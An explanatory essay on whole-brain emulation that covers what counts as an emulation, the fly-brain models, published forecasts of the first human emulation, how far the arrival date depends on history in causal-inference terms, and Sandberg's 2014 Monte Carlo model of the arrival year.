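# When whole-brain emulation might arrive, and how far the date depends on how history went

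## What whole-brain emulation is and what its forecasts predict

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed technology for running a brain on a computer. Researchers would map the brain in fine detail, build a software model of how its parts interact, and run the model so that it behaves as the original brain would have. It is popularly called "uploading". Many of its supporters in neuroscience want an emulated brain that they could stop, alter and rerun to study a disease or test a drug. Others hope to use the technology to build human-like AI, and some hope to outlive their own bodies. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

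Nobody has emulated a human or mouse brain. Forecasts of the first human emulation range from the 2040s to the end of the century, partly because forecasters are predicting different events.

### Emulation and imitation

The usual definition comes from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap that grew out of a workshop at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. A simulation, in their usage, matches what a system does as seen from outside. An emulation arrives at the same outward behaviour by reproducing the internal chain of cause and effect, at some chosen level of detail. They also put it formally. Let a system have a state x(t), which changes by a rule f under inputs I, and let a function g turn the state into outputs O:

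x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with its own rule F, simulates the first if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs to within some tolerance. It emulates the first if F is also the same as the first system's rule, f, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

Applied strictly, this standard is too demanding for any model of a brain. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so two copies that start out very slightly different soon drift apart. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that whatever the copy does is something the original might have done.

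A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, is a simulation in this sense. Zanichelli and colleagues imagine one trained on a person's diary. It picks up the writer's style and opinions, but if someone asks about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent a plausible one. An emulation of the diarist would retrieve the memory or report having none. The diary holds far less information than the diarist's brain, and many different inner workings could produce the same text. Emulations and simulations differ in mechanism, not necessarily in quality, and a crude emulation could easily be a worse mimic than a good language model.

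### The parts of a brain and the three tasks

A neuron is a cell that fires brief electrical pulses called spikes. It signals other neurons across junctions called synapses, mostly by releasing chemicals that make the next cell more or less likely to fire. Synapses strengthen and weaken with use, and much of learning seems to consist of these changes. A connectome is a complete map of the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them.

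*State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web summary of a report by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), gives the worm *C. elegans* about 300 neurons, the adult fruit fly 140,000, the mouse 70 million and the human 86 billion. The worm has about 6,200 synapses and the fly some 50 million. For humans, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, gives 170 trillion. The neuron counts depend on where one draws the boundary of the brain. A recent map of a male fly's whole central nervous system contains over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*.

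Emulating any of these animals involves three tasks. One is to record activity in living brains. Electrodes detect individual spikes, but only from hundreds or a few thousand neurons at a time. Other methods use fluorescent proteins that light up when a neuron is active. A microscope can then follow up to a million neurons, but usually too slowly to separate one spike from the next.

Another approach is to map the brain's structure, which can only be done after death. Researchers preserve the tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice in an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes in a step called proofreading. Electron microscopes show shape but very little chemistry. Expansion microscopy, a newer method, swells the tissue in a gel until an ordinary light microscope can resolve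 its fine structure, and it retains labels on particular proteins.

The remaining task is to build a model that runs. Each neuron becomes a set of equations with adjustable numbers, such as how quickly the cell recovers after a spike and how strong each synapse is. The connectome determines which equations feed into which. The recordings help to set the numbers and are also used to check the finished model. A simulated or robotic body supplies the model's sensory input and carries out its movements.

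In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom had divided the work differently, into scanning a brain, interpreting the scan and simulating the result. They already questioned how much an image of a dead synapse would reveal about how it had worked. That problem is still open, which is why recording is now listed separately. Complete recordings of a human brain are out of reach for the foreseeable future, so Zanichelli and colleagues propose to learn how structure relates to function in small animals and then apply this to large ones.

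### Levels of detail

A model can include more or less biological detail. The 2008 roadmap distinguishes eleven levels of detail, adapted from a scheme that John Fiala introduced at the workshop. Each level from 4 to 10 includes what the previous level tracked and adds to it.

| Level | What the model tracks |
|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | Information processing in the abstract, as in classic AI |
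| 2. Brain region connectivity | Whole regions as units, wired on the plan common to the species |
| 3. Analog network population | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4. Spiking neural network | Firing of neurons and changing states of synapses |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, ion concentrations, currents and voltages |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters |
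| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and gene expression |
| 8. States of protein complexes | How proteins have assembled |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where in the cell those assemblies sit |
| 10. Single molecules | Positions and random behaviour of individual molecules |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

The upper levels of the list need little computing but a great deal of understanding, because somebody has to know what a brain region computes before writing a program that does the same. Near the bottom, the physics is familiar, but the amounts of data and computing needed are enormous, perhaps impossibly so at level 11.

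In an informal poll at the workshop, participants roughly agreed on levels 4 to 6, which would mean scanning at about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres. Two participants were more hopeful about simpler models, and two others suspected that early emulations would need elements of levels 8 and 9. The poll covered only about a dozen people with an interest in the project, so it is weak evidence.

Any of the middle levels can suffice only if the brain has what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that a summary of the details below that level predicts everything that matters above it. Computers have this property. A programmer can emulate an old games console by copying what its chips do to ones and zeros, without modelling the electric currents inside them. A turbulent fluid lacks scale separation, so nobody can predict the large swirls without tracking the small ones. If brains resembled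 turbulence at every level, emulation would be infeasible.

Sandberg and Bostrom guessed that an emulation would very likely need signalling chemicals and ion channels that biologists had yet to discover, though these would be easy to add once known. They rated glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, as only a possible requirement, but fine-grained processing in glia would raise storage needs at least tenfold. Seventeen years later, Zanichelli and colleagues still count glia, signalling chemicals and specific proteins among the unknowns.

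To find out how much detail an emulation needs, researchers would have to measure the wiring, molecules and activity of a single animal. They could then build models of it at several levels of detail and see which ones failed to match the animal. No such dataset exists, since nobody has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once, spike by spike. Even a good match would leave some doubt, because a model with thousands of adjustable numbers per neuron can fit a short recording without working the way the brain does. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore also want experiments in which researchers switch chosen neurons on and off and compare the model's response with the animal's.

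### What has to run for the date to count

The arrival year is the year the first human whole-brain emulation runs, under a stated definition. Definitions differ in at least four ways, each of which can change the arrival year.

Sandberg and Bostrom separate a "species generic" emulation, which shows the full range of human behaviour and can learn as people do, from an "individual" one, which resembles one particular brain more than any other and keeps most of its memories and skills. Builders of a generic emulation can pool data from many brains. For this reason, Max Schons, who led the 2025 report, expects the first emulations to be generic (*Building Brains on a Computer*, 2026). Copying a particular person is harder, and nobody knows by how much. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), on preserving people after death in the hope of reviving them, records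 many disagreements about how much detail personal identity requires. Most people in that field respond by trying to preserve as much molecular structure as they can.

This matters when one compares forecasts from different years. In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014), Sandberg had in mind a one-to-one model made by automatically scanning a brain. *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014) required "thoughts, feelings, memories, and skills intact". Schons's date is for a generic model, which is a different target, so comparing it with a date from 2014 doesn't show that the wait has shortened.

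The 2008 definition allows an emulation to run at a different speed from a brain. In 2024 a team at Fudan University in China ran a model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, on about 14,000 GPUs, the processors that also run AI systems. Schons reports that it ran at 1/120 of natural speed, so five minutes of brain time took about ten hours. By neuron count alone, human emulation arrived in 2024, but the model's wiring disqualifies it under the 2008 definition. The team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells, and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number.

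Most existing models keep the strengths of their connections fixed. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* suggests that a human emulation of this kind could behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not form new memories. It would fall short even of the species generic standard, which includes a full capacity to learn. Whether an emulation must learn may also affect how much detail it needs. The memo points out that people who lose a good deal of brain tissue can often still think and speak, whereas a dose of a benzodiazepine is enough to impair memory formation. If that contrast is a fair guide, a model with fixed connections might need only level 4 or 5, while one that learns would have to simulate proteins.

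A first demonstration could cost tens of billions of dollars and still count. Emulations would do ordinary jobs only in a later year, after costs had fallen a long way, and the 2008 roadmap treats this as a separate and higher criterion. The memo estimates that running a single emulation in real time would take 10,000 to 40,000 chips comparable to Nvidia's H100. A language model drafted most of the appendix behind that estimate, so only its rough size deserves any trust.

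Work on the fruit fly illustrates these choices. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the fly's brain that took its wiring from the connectome. They fed simulated sugar signals into its taste neurons, and the resulting activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems said it had connected a brain emulation based on this work to a virtual body and produced several behaviours. Eon had released code for the brain model but not for the connection to the body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*.

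Eon's model has over 125,000 neurons, roughly nine-tenths of the fly's 140,000. That is close to the 90 per cent that Zanichelli and colleagues first required of a "whole brain" model, but below the 95 per cent in their later web summary. Because its wiring comes from real tissue, it can fairly be called a coarse emulation. The published evidence does not support calling it a species-generic emulation, because Shiu's team had silenced most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering with feeding, and their fly could not learn, fly or sing. The model also fails to meet Schons's stricter criteria in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, which require connections that grow and disappear, non-neuronal cells and interacting chemical signalling systems.

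Other fly demos, built on the newer male connectome, spread online in September 2026. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of the demos whose code he could trace did not run the full loop from sensation to movement, and wrote that nobody had uploaded a fly. So a forecaster asking when the first fly emulation arrived could now answer 2024, 2026, or not yet.

The forecasts for humans below allow the same latitude. Three of the four are also not fully independent. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, gave its view in a May 2026 article about the 2025 report, which Schons led and an Allen Institute investigator co-wrote. The LessWrong memo relies mainly on the same report. The memo measures its timeline from the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do.

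| Forecast | Arrival of the first human emulation | What has to run |
|---|---|---|
| Sandberg, 2014 | A significant chance before 2064, if emulation is feasible at all | A one-to-one model from an automatic scan of a brain, with a real or virtual body |
| Schons, 2026 | Late 2040s on optimistic assumptions, possibly 20 to 50 years later | A generic model, with no particular person's memories |
| Allen Institute, 2026 | "Likely a few decades away" | A model that behaves as it does for the same reasons as a real brain |
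| *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, 2026 | About six months after AGI at the very earliest, more realistically over a year | A model from a scanned human brain, after trials on mice |

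## What it means for an arrival date to depend on history

Nobody can observe the arrival year yet, so forecasters compute it from other quantities, called inputs, such as the price of computing, the cost of scanning, money, staff, and knowledge of neurons. A driver is whatever makes an input change. Demand for chips to play games and train AI systems is a driver because it leads to mass production, which lowers the price of computing. A foundation's decision to pay for a brain map is also a driver, and the money it provides is an input.

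If history had gone differently, the inputs to today's forecasts might be different. Chips might cost ten times as much, for example, and any forecaster could see that emulation would then probably come later. But a different history could also have changed the arrival date without changing any of those inputs. The same number of scientists might have spent the same budget on a scanning method that turned out to be a dead end. A forecast based on those inputs would give the same arrival year for that world as for ours.

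### Three questions about one date

Let H stand for history up to some chosen year, I for the inputs and Y for the arrival year. U is chance, which here covers everything else that affects the outcome. Then

Y = f(H, I, U)

The inputs are partly a product of history, so let I(h) be the inputs that a past h produces. Let h be the actual past and h′ a changed one. The question "Does the date depend on history?" can then mean three things.

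| Question | Formula | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Total dependence on history | f(h′, I(h′), U) − f(h, I(h), U) | Two pasts, with the inputs free to change as well |
| Dependence with inputs held fixed | f(h′, i, U) − f(h, i, U) | Two pasts, with the inputs at the same values, i, in both |
| Chance spread | Spread of f(h, i, U) as U varies | Reruns of one past with one set of inputs |

Both differences are between runs with the same luck. Luck can also change the inputs, which counts toward a forecaster's full uncertainty but not toward chance spread. If emulation never arrives in one of the pasts, there is no difference in years to compute, so one has to compare the probabilities of arrival by a given year instead.

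### The latest of three dates

Suppose that an emulation needs hardware, scanning and neuroscience, and that they will be ready in 2050, 2045 and 2060. The figures are invented. Emulation has to wait for the last of them:

Y = max(2050, 2045, 2060) = 2060

The bottleneck is the required technology that arrives last, in this case neuroscience. If scanning came ten years later, it would be ready in 2055, five years before anyone could use it, so emulation would still arrive in 2060. A ten-year delay to neuroscience would move arrival to 2070.

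Scanning could be ready 15 years late, and hardware ten, without delaying emulation. Only a delay beyond that margin matters, so holding up scanning by 20 years would delay arrival by five. Neuroscience is the bottleneck, so if it came ten years early, emulation would arrive in 2050 instead of 2060. A further ten years would gain nothing because the hardware would not be ready before 2050. Proof that an inventor advanced brain scanning by a decade would therefore not show that emulation will arrive any sooner.

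Progress in each of the three fields affects the others, although the reasoning so far assumes it doesn't. For example, neuroscientists learn from scans. If each year of delay in scanning delayed neuroscience by six months, the ten-year delay would push neuroscience, and arrival with it, to 2065.

The same formula shows how chance affects the arrival date. If the neuroscience date could fall anywhere between 2040 and 2070 on different reruns of history, and the other two dates stayed the same, arrival would fall between 2050 and 2070, because the hardware wouldn't be ready until 2050. Sandberg's 2014 Monte Carlo model works similarly but uses probabilities instead of single dates.

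### The controlled direct effect

Dependence with inputs held fixed is a case of what the computer scientist Judea Pearl calls a controlled direct effect in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2013, first published in 2001). This is the change in an outcome Y when a cause X goes from one value to another while the variables Z that lie between them are held at chosen values. Here X is history, Z is the inputs and Y is the arrival year, which corresponds to the middle row of the table. Pearl's total effect, which lets Z respond to X, corresponds to the top row.

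One of Pearl's examples shows why both the total and the direct effect are useful. Doctors suspected a birth-control pill of causing thrombosis. The pill also prevents pregnancy, which raises the risk of thrombosis, so the total effect depends on how likely the women were to become pregnant without the pill. The direct effect is a biological relationship that should be much the same in any population. Forecasters similarly hope for a formula that works for any plausible past. If the arrival date depends little on history when the formula's inputs are held fixed, they can ignore how those inputs came about. If it depends heavily on history even then, the formula omits something important.

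The pill example also shows that the two effects can have opposite signs. A changed past might make chips cheaper but steer neuroscientists towards worse methods. Total dependence could then be near zero, even if dependence with inputs held fixed was many years.

The answer can also depend on the values at which the inputs are fixed. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, which works only in the presence of aspirin. If aspirin is fixed at zero, the drug has no effect, but if it is fixed at a normal dose, the drug works. Similarly, programmers might write very efficient simulation software in one past but not in another. With cheap chips, the hardware is ready in 2050 with the software and 2060 without it. The neuroscience isn't ready until 2060 either way, so the software doesn't change the arrival date. With expensive chips, the hardware dates are 2065 and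 2075, so the same software makes emulation arrive ten years earlier.

The natural choice is to fix the inputs at the values they actually took. Pearl's natural direct effect does this by holding Z at the value it would have had under the original X. For a single run of history, it equals the controlled effect at the actual inputs. The two can differ when averaged over many runs, because the inputs vary from run to run. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) traces the idea to work by Robins and Greenland in 1992, and notes that the controlled and natural effects are the same in linear models. Taking the latest of three dates is not linear, so a forecaster has to say which effect they mean.

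### Replaying the tape

Biologists have had a version of this argument since the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould proposed a thought experiment in his book *Wonderful Life*, in which the history of life is rewound to some point in the past and run again to see whether the result looks anything like the original. Gould expected it to look radically different. But he described the set-up inconsistently, as the philosopher John Beatty points out in the blog post *Replaying Life's Tape – No Miracles Required*. In one passage the replay begins "from an identical starting point", while in another someone slightly changes an early event first.

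Beatty's earlier paper, *Replaying Life's Tape* (2006), distinguishes two senses of contingency that match these set-ups. In the unpredictability sense, the same starting point can lead to different outcomes. In the causal-dependence sense, the outcome depends on the starting point. Beatty also suggests combining them, so that in a historically contingent sequence the earlier states are necessary, or nearly so, for the outcome but do not guarantee it.

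Unpredictability corresponds to chance spread. For causal dependence, Gould claimed that different ancestors would lead to different descendants even in indistinguishable environments. If we treat ancestry as the history and the environment as the inputs, this is dependence with inputs held fixed, which is a stronger claim than total dependence on history. For example, whales and fish both lack legs, which suits swimming, but whales still have rudimentary pelvises because their ancestors had four legs. Beatty's contrasting case is a marble at the bottom of a bowl, which could have rolled there from anywhere inside the lip, so its position doesn't show where it started.

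An experiment by the biologist Richard Lenski comes close to a real replay of history. His team started twelve populations of *E. coli* from identical clones and kept them in identical conditions, with food that included citrate, which the bacteria could not use. After 30,000 generations none of the populations had evolved the ability to use it, but by 31,500 one had. The team had frozen samples every 500 generations, so they could thaw earlier members of that lineage and run its evolution again. The ability appeared repeatedly in these reruns. The twelve populations had diverged by chance, and by some point one of them had become prone to evolving this ability.

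How much the arrival year varies by chance must also depend on when the reruns of history begin. Reruns from 1950 could produce very different arrival years, while reruns from a year before the first emulation would probably agree closely. An estimate of this variation means little without the starting year.

Ben-Menahem's *Historical contingency* (1997) places outcomes on a scale from necessary to contingent according to how sensitive they are to initial conditions. The definition does not mention chance or depend on whether events have causes, so a fully caused event can still be highly contingent if a small earlier change would have prevented it. In the three-date example, scanning delays of up to 15 years do not change the arrival year, and each further year of delay postpones arrival by a year.

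Beatty objects that sensitivity to initial conditions leaves out where the differences in those conditions come from. Altering the starting point doesn't show whether the alteration was ever a real possibility. This is a good reason to ask about chance spread separately, though chance spread doesn't require the universe to be fundamentally random, because U can include small unrecorded facts, such as who sat next to whom at a conference. *Contingentism and Inevitabilism in History of Science* makes the related point that asking whether we were bound to end up where we are means asking whether most possible paths converge there.

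Whether reruns of history converge also depends on how one describes the outcome. Beatty discusses a study by Jonathan Losos and colleagues of *Anolis* lizards on four Caribbean islands. No species lives on more than one island, but the same four types live on all of them: a short-legged type suited to twigs, a longer-legged type suited to tree trunks and the ground, and two types suited to other parts of the tree. Similarly, "somebody emulates a human brain this century" could be true in nearly every rerun even if the year, laboratory and scanning method differed each time.

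### How finely to describe the inputs

The choice of inputs can settle how much the arrival date depends on history before anyone looks at evidence. In the example with three dates, suppose nobody had made some discovery about synapses, so that neuroscience is ready in 2070. If the inputs are the price of computing, the cost of scanning, money and staff, the original and changed pasts can share them all, and the dependence with inputs held fixed is ten years. If knowledge of neurons is also an input and has the same value in both pasts, the changed past must contain what the discovery taught, even though nobody made it in the usual way. Arrival then returns to 2060, and the dependence is zero.

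If the inputs are described in enough detail, the separate effect of history is always zero, because the past can affect the future only through the present. If the inputs described the present completely, down to the notes in every laboratory and the habits of every scientist, H would drop out and the formula would become Y = f(I, U). History would then pass the test of irrelevance, but only because the inputs already included its effects. Pearl's definition of a direct effect also depends on which variables are in the model, since a direct effect becomes indirect when someone adds a variable that lies between cause and effect.

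A very short list of inputs fails for the opposite reason. If the price of chips were the only input, almost everything else would count as history, and a date that depended heavily on history would show only that emulation takes more than chips.

The most informative lists contain quantities that somebody could measure before emulation arrives, without knowing which discoveries will matter. Examples are the price of a unit of computing, the cost of scanning and proofreading a cubic millimetre of brain, and the number of people working on the problem. Knowledge is harder to measure. The share of cell types for which a tested model exists would be a reasonable measure, since two pasts could agree on that figure and still differ in what their scientists had learned. "Knowing how to emulate a brain" restates the outcome, so it doesn't count as an input. If adding knowledge to the list changes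 the result from ten years to zero, a forecaster should report both numbers.

Holding more inputs fixed also makes evidence scarcer. Virmajoki (2020) explains in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals* that if a kind of event has always had certain effects, there are no real cases of those effects without the event. His example is a Finland that never fought the Winter War against the Soviet Union but still allied itself with Germany. The equivalent here would be a field that missed a major discovery but had the same knowledge, money and staff. The closest real cases are inventions that several people made independently, so studies of them matter to this question. Virmajoki sees no general rule for choosing between versions of a counterfactual that hold such inputs fixed and versions that don't. Both can be interesting, as long as it is clear which is meant.

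### One date or the whole path

"The same inputs" could mean the same inputs today or the same inputs in every year until emulation arrives. Suppose the neuroscience needs another 17,000 person-years of work. Starting in 2026, 500 people would take 34 years to finish it, so emulation would arrive in 2060. A different past could also lead to 500 people in 2026, but with a foundation already committed to doubling the staff in 2036. The original staff would complete 5,000 person-years by then, and 1,000 people would finish the remaining 12,000 in 2048. The hardware wouldn't be ready until 2050, so emulation would arrive that year.

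This change to the past shifts the arrival date by ten years if we fix the inputs only in 2026, but has no effect if we fix them along the whole path, because the extra staff never arrive. Inputs measured at one date leave out the drivers already at work, and can also leave out lasting effects of the past. For example, 500 people who have worked together since 1995 may know things that 500 recent recruits don't.

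Statisticians meet a related difficulty when treatments come in sequence. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) includes an example in which nobody can define the natural direct effect, because it is unclear whether that effect starts before or after another variable takes its value. Fixing a whole path avoids some of that ambiguity, but it requires a stranger counterfactual, in which something cancels the changed past's effect on the inputs every year.

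### Changing the forecast without changing the event

A different past can change when people expect emulation without changing when it arrives. Without the 2025 report by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, neither the Allen Institute's forecast nor the LessWrong memo's would exist in its present form, but that doesn't mean emulation would arrive in a different year. To show that the report affects the arrival date, one would need to link it to the work itself, for example through a funder who read it and paid for a larger microscope. Without such a link, evidence that published dates depend on who wrote what is only evidence about forecasters.

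### Rules for a disciplined counterfactual

Every claim about dependence on history describes a past that never happened, and people can easily invent pasts that suit them. The philosopher David Lewis gave a general account of which imagined past to use. On his account, it should match the actual past exactly until shortly before the change, depart from it through a small, local exception to the laws of nature (a "small miracle"), and obey the laws from then on. In his best-known example, President Nixon presses a button wired to a nuclear missile. The world to consider is one in which the missile launches, however large the consequences, even though a world with a faulty wire would look much more like ours afterwards.

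Lewis also thought that one should not normally reason backwards from the change. *David Lewis's Counterfactual Arrow of Time* (Pruss, 2003) summarises his view as being that it is usually false that an earlier event would have been different if a later one had been. Someone who imagines a world without expansion microscopy should not infer that funding had been poor beforehand. That would add a second change, which might account for most of the difference in the arrival date.

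Philosophers dispute the details. Elga, in *Statistical mechanics and the asymmetry of counterfactual dependence*, argues that in many ordinary cases Lewis's analysis fails to give the result that later events depend on earlier ones but not the reverse. Beatty would do without miracles, because if chance is real, one can rewind to a moment when either outcome was possible. On either view, the practical advice for historians is much the same, which is to look for a change that nearly happened.

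In 1996 the political scientists Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin drew up six criteria for judging counterfactuals. A counterfactual should state the change and its supposed result clearly, make assumptions that are consistent with each other and with the change, and rewrite as little established history as possible. Its reasoning should agree with well-supported theories and statistics, and have implications that can be tested elsewhere. Levy (2015) revises and extends the list in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*.

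Changing "as little history as possible" rules out broad or vague counterfactuals. Levy's model case is the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914, which could easily have failed. Even there, it matters whether the gunman missed, killed only the archduke's wife, or never fired. A comparable case for emulation would be a close vote on a research grant. "If governments had always taken neuroscience seriously" is too broad, because whatever produced such governments would have changed a great deal else. Levy adds that the results of an easily avoidable event may still have been unavoidable. In the three-date example, one committee's vote could delay scanning by ten years without changing the arrival year.

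Consistency is a particular problem for dependence with inputs held fixed. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that without railways the American economy would have developed other technologies, including the car. The philosopher Jon Elster replied that a society able to build cars could have built railways. Similarly, a world without video games but with today's chip prices needs some other buyer for the chips. Virmajoki thinks Elster's kind of objection is misplaced, because we can stipulate that there were no railways without changing any theory about technology. Stipulation is enough to define the question, but not to gather evidence, because the historical record has no cases where chip prices stayed the same for no reason.

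Levy also asks whether history might have returned to its old course. After a Vietcong attack on the American base at Pleiku in 1965, the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy remarked that Pleikus are like streetcars, because if you miss one, another will come along shortly. Similarly, if another laboratory would have invented expansion microscopy three years later, removing its inventors from history would delay the technique by three years. That would not change the arrival date in the three-date example, where scanning has 15 years of slack.

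Closeness in time is the criterion that emulation meets least well. Levy warns that every extra link between a change and its supposed result gives something else another chance to intervene. If each of five steps is 80 per cent likely given the one before, all five happen only about a third of the time. Any counterfactual linking a past decision to an emulation in 2060 has many more steps than that. So we can be more confident that a decision brought forward the first complete map of a fly's brain than that it brought forward the first human emulation.

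## A simulation model of the arrival year

The price of computing is a convenient starting point for a forecast because it has one of the longest records of any input. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom worked out how much computing an emulation would need at each level of detail, then looked for the year when a project could afford that much.

### Where the computing trend meets the requirement

The requirement is a product of three numbers: how many things the model tracks, how many arithmetic operations it takes to update one of them, and how many updates the model makes per second. At level 5, electrophysiology, Sandberg and Bostrom divided the brain's neurons into 10¹⁵ compartments, short segments with one voltage each. A compartment needs about 1,000 operations per update and 10,000 updates a second, so

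10¹⁵ × 10³ × 10⁴ = 10²² operations per second

The model uses decades of computer prices to project how much processing power money will buy. Processing power per dollar had grown tenfold about every 6.4 years for ordinary commercial machines and every 3.7 years for supercomputers. The model extends both trends until $1 million buys enough to emulate one human brain in real time.

| Level of detail | Operations per second | Year on the commercial trend | Year on the supercomputer trend |
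|---|---|---|---|
| 4. Spiking neural network | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2019 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10²² | 2068 | 2033 |
| 6. Metabolome | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2044 |
| 7. Proteome | 10²⁶ | 2093 | 2048 |
| 10. Single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2201 | 2111 |

A billion dollars buys a thousand times more computing power than a million, which brings the commercial dates forward by 19 years and the supercomputer dates by 11. Level 5 would then be affordable in 2049 even on the slower trend. This fits the paper's rough conclusion that human brain emulation should be possible before mid-century if electrophysiology is detailed enough.

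The supercomputer dates are too early for a budget of $1 million. They fit a machine like Roadrunner, the fastest supercomputer of 2008, which managed about 10¹⁵ operations a second and cost around $100 million. A million dollars would have bought a hundredth of that computing power, and at a tenfold gain every 3.7 years, closing the gap takes over seven years. By the formula in the roadmap's appendix, the dates should be about 2026 for level 4, 2041 for level 5 and 2052 for level 6. The two trends still give dates 27 years apart for level 5.

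The choice of period matters even more. When Sandberg and Bostrom fitted the price record in 20-year windows, a tenfold gain took roughly 4.4, 8.7 or 3.5 years, depending on the window. Their formula puts level 5 in 2045 at the fastest of these rates and in 2102 at the slowest. The slow period fell in the 1970s and 1980s, and they suspect that the spread of cheap home computers with weak processors caused it. If they are right, home computer purchases changed the trend used to forecast brain emulation, which is a small example of total dependence on history.

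These dates are for hardware alone. They do not depend on anyone having scanned a brain by then or knowing how to turn the scan into a model.

### Sandberg's model step by step

Sandberg's 2014 model still calculates when the trend meets the requirement, but it replaces each fixed number with a range and adds dates for scanning and neuroscience. In this Monte Carlo model, a program draws a random value for every uncertain quantity, computes the result, and repeats this until the results form a distribution. Sandberg generated 100,000 scenarios.

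For each scenario, the program first draws a level of detail from a bell curve centred near detailed electrophysiology, with a spread of one level. The centre comes from the 2007 workshop participants' views. The level determines how much computing the emulation needs. The program then draws a budget for that computing, between $1 million and $1 billion, with every tenfold range equally likely.

Sandberg next modeled the price of computing. He expected physical limits to end the exponential trend eventually, so he fitted an S-shaped curve, which rises and then levels off. To represent uncertainty about the curve's shape, he repeatedly drew random samples of data points from the historical record, allowing repeats, and fitted a new curve to each sample. Hardware is ready in the first year when the drawn budget can buy the required computing at the price on the drawn curve. If the curve levels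 off too soon, the hardware is never ready.

In the model, neither scanning nor neuroscience can begin until a research start, which the program places at some point in the 30 years after 2014. Sandberg knew that several large brain-mapping projects were already under way, but he defined the start as a shift from exploratory work on small samples to an industrial effort aimed at whole brains. He treated scanning after the start as engineering on the scale of the Human Genome Project, taking about ten years with a standard deviation of ten years. About one in six of the durations drawn is negative, and in those cases he drops the minus sign.

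Neuroscience, here meaning the knowledge needed to turn a scan into a running model, begins at the same time but has a standard deviation of 30 years. Sandberg called it the hardest part to estimate. Nobody can tell how long the problem should take without knowing what kind of problem it is, and researchers may have done most of the work by the time they find out.

The arrival year is the latest of the three dates:

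arrival = max(hardware, start + scanning time, start + neuroscience time)

Scanning and neuroscience tend to be early or late together because they share a starting date. Hardware progresses independently of both.

### The results and their condition

Among scenarios in which emulation arrives, the median arrival year is 2064. It arrives by 2053 in a quarter of them, by 2080 in three-quarters, and before 2040 in only 2.4 per cent. Hardware is the bottleneck in 56 per cent of these scenarios, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent.

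In another 20 per cent of all scenarios, hardware never becomes good enough. Counting these, the chance of emulation by 2064 is 40 per cent, and it reaches 50 per cent only in the early 2070s. Sandberg warned against treating the 20 per cent as a serious estimate. The model also assumes that brains are computable and that scans can capture what matters. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves out these conditions when it gives a probability of about 50 per cent by 2064, and it credits that figure to the 2008 roadmap, which does not contain it.

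The first versions of the model used computing prices that the economist William Nordhaus published in 2001. For the final version, Sandberg switched to data that Koh and Magee published in 2006. He also tried a plain exponential curve, which never levels off.

| Computing curve | Median arrival, if it arrives | Middle half of dates | Never arrives | Hardware last | Scanning last | Neuroscience last |
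|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 data, levelling off | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 20% | 56% | 8% | 35% |
| 2001 data, levelling off | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 51% | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Plain exponential | 2115 | 2101–2129 | 0% | Nearly always | Rarely | Rarely |

The median arrival year is five years earlier on the older data, largely because the median counts only the scenarios in which emulation arrives. Computing levels off lower on those data, so most scenarios that need a lot of it never succeed, and those left in the median need less computing and arrive early. Across all scenarios, the older data give less than a 30 per cent chance of emulation by 2064, compared with 40 per cent on the newer data. The chance never reaches 50 per cent, because more than half of the scenarios never succeed.

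Which technology comes last also affects how much warning people would have. If it is hardware, laboratories will probably have emulated smaller animals first, and anyone can extend the price curve to estimate when emulating a human brain will become affordable. If it is neuroscience, a breakthrough could follow decades of apparent stagnation. By then computing might be so cheap that millions of emulations would soon follow the first. In a quarter of the scenarios in which scanning or neuroscience comes last, $1 million would run at least several billion emulations at once on the day of arrival. Sandberg was unsure how plausible such cases were.

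### The ceiling on computing

The economist Robin Hanson, who had encouraged Sandberg to build the model, objected to the levelling curve. On the older data, costs approach their floor by about 2040. Hanson could believe that the fall in computing costs will slow, but he found it very implausible that it will soon stop for good while artificial computing remains far more expensive than biological brains, which seem far from optimal themselves. He also pointed out that the model's budget never grows, as if the economy had stopped growing too.

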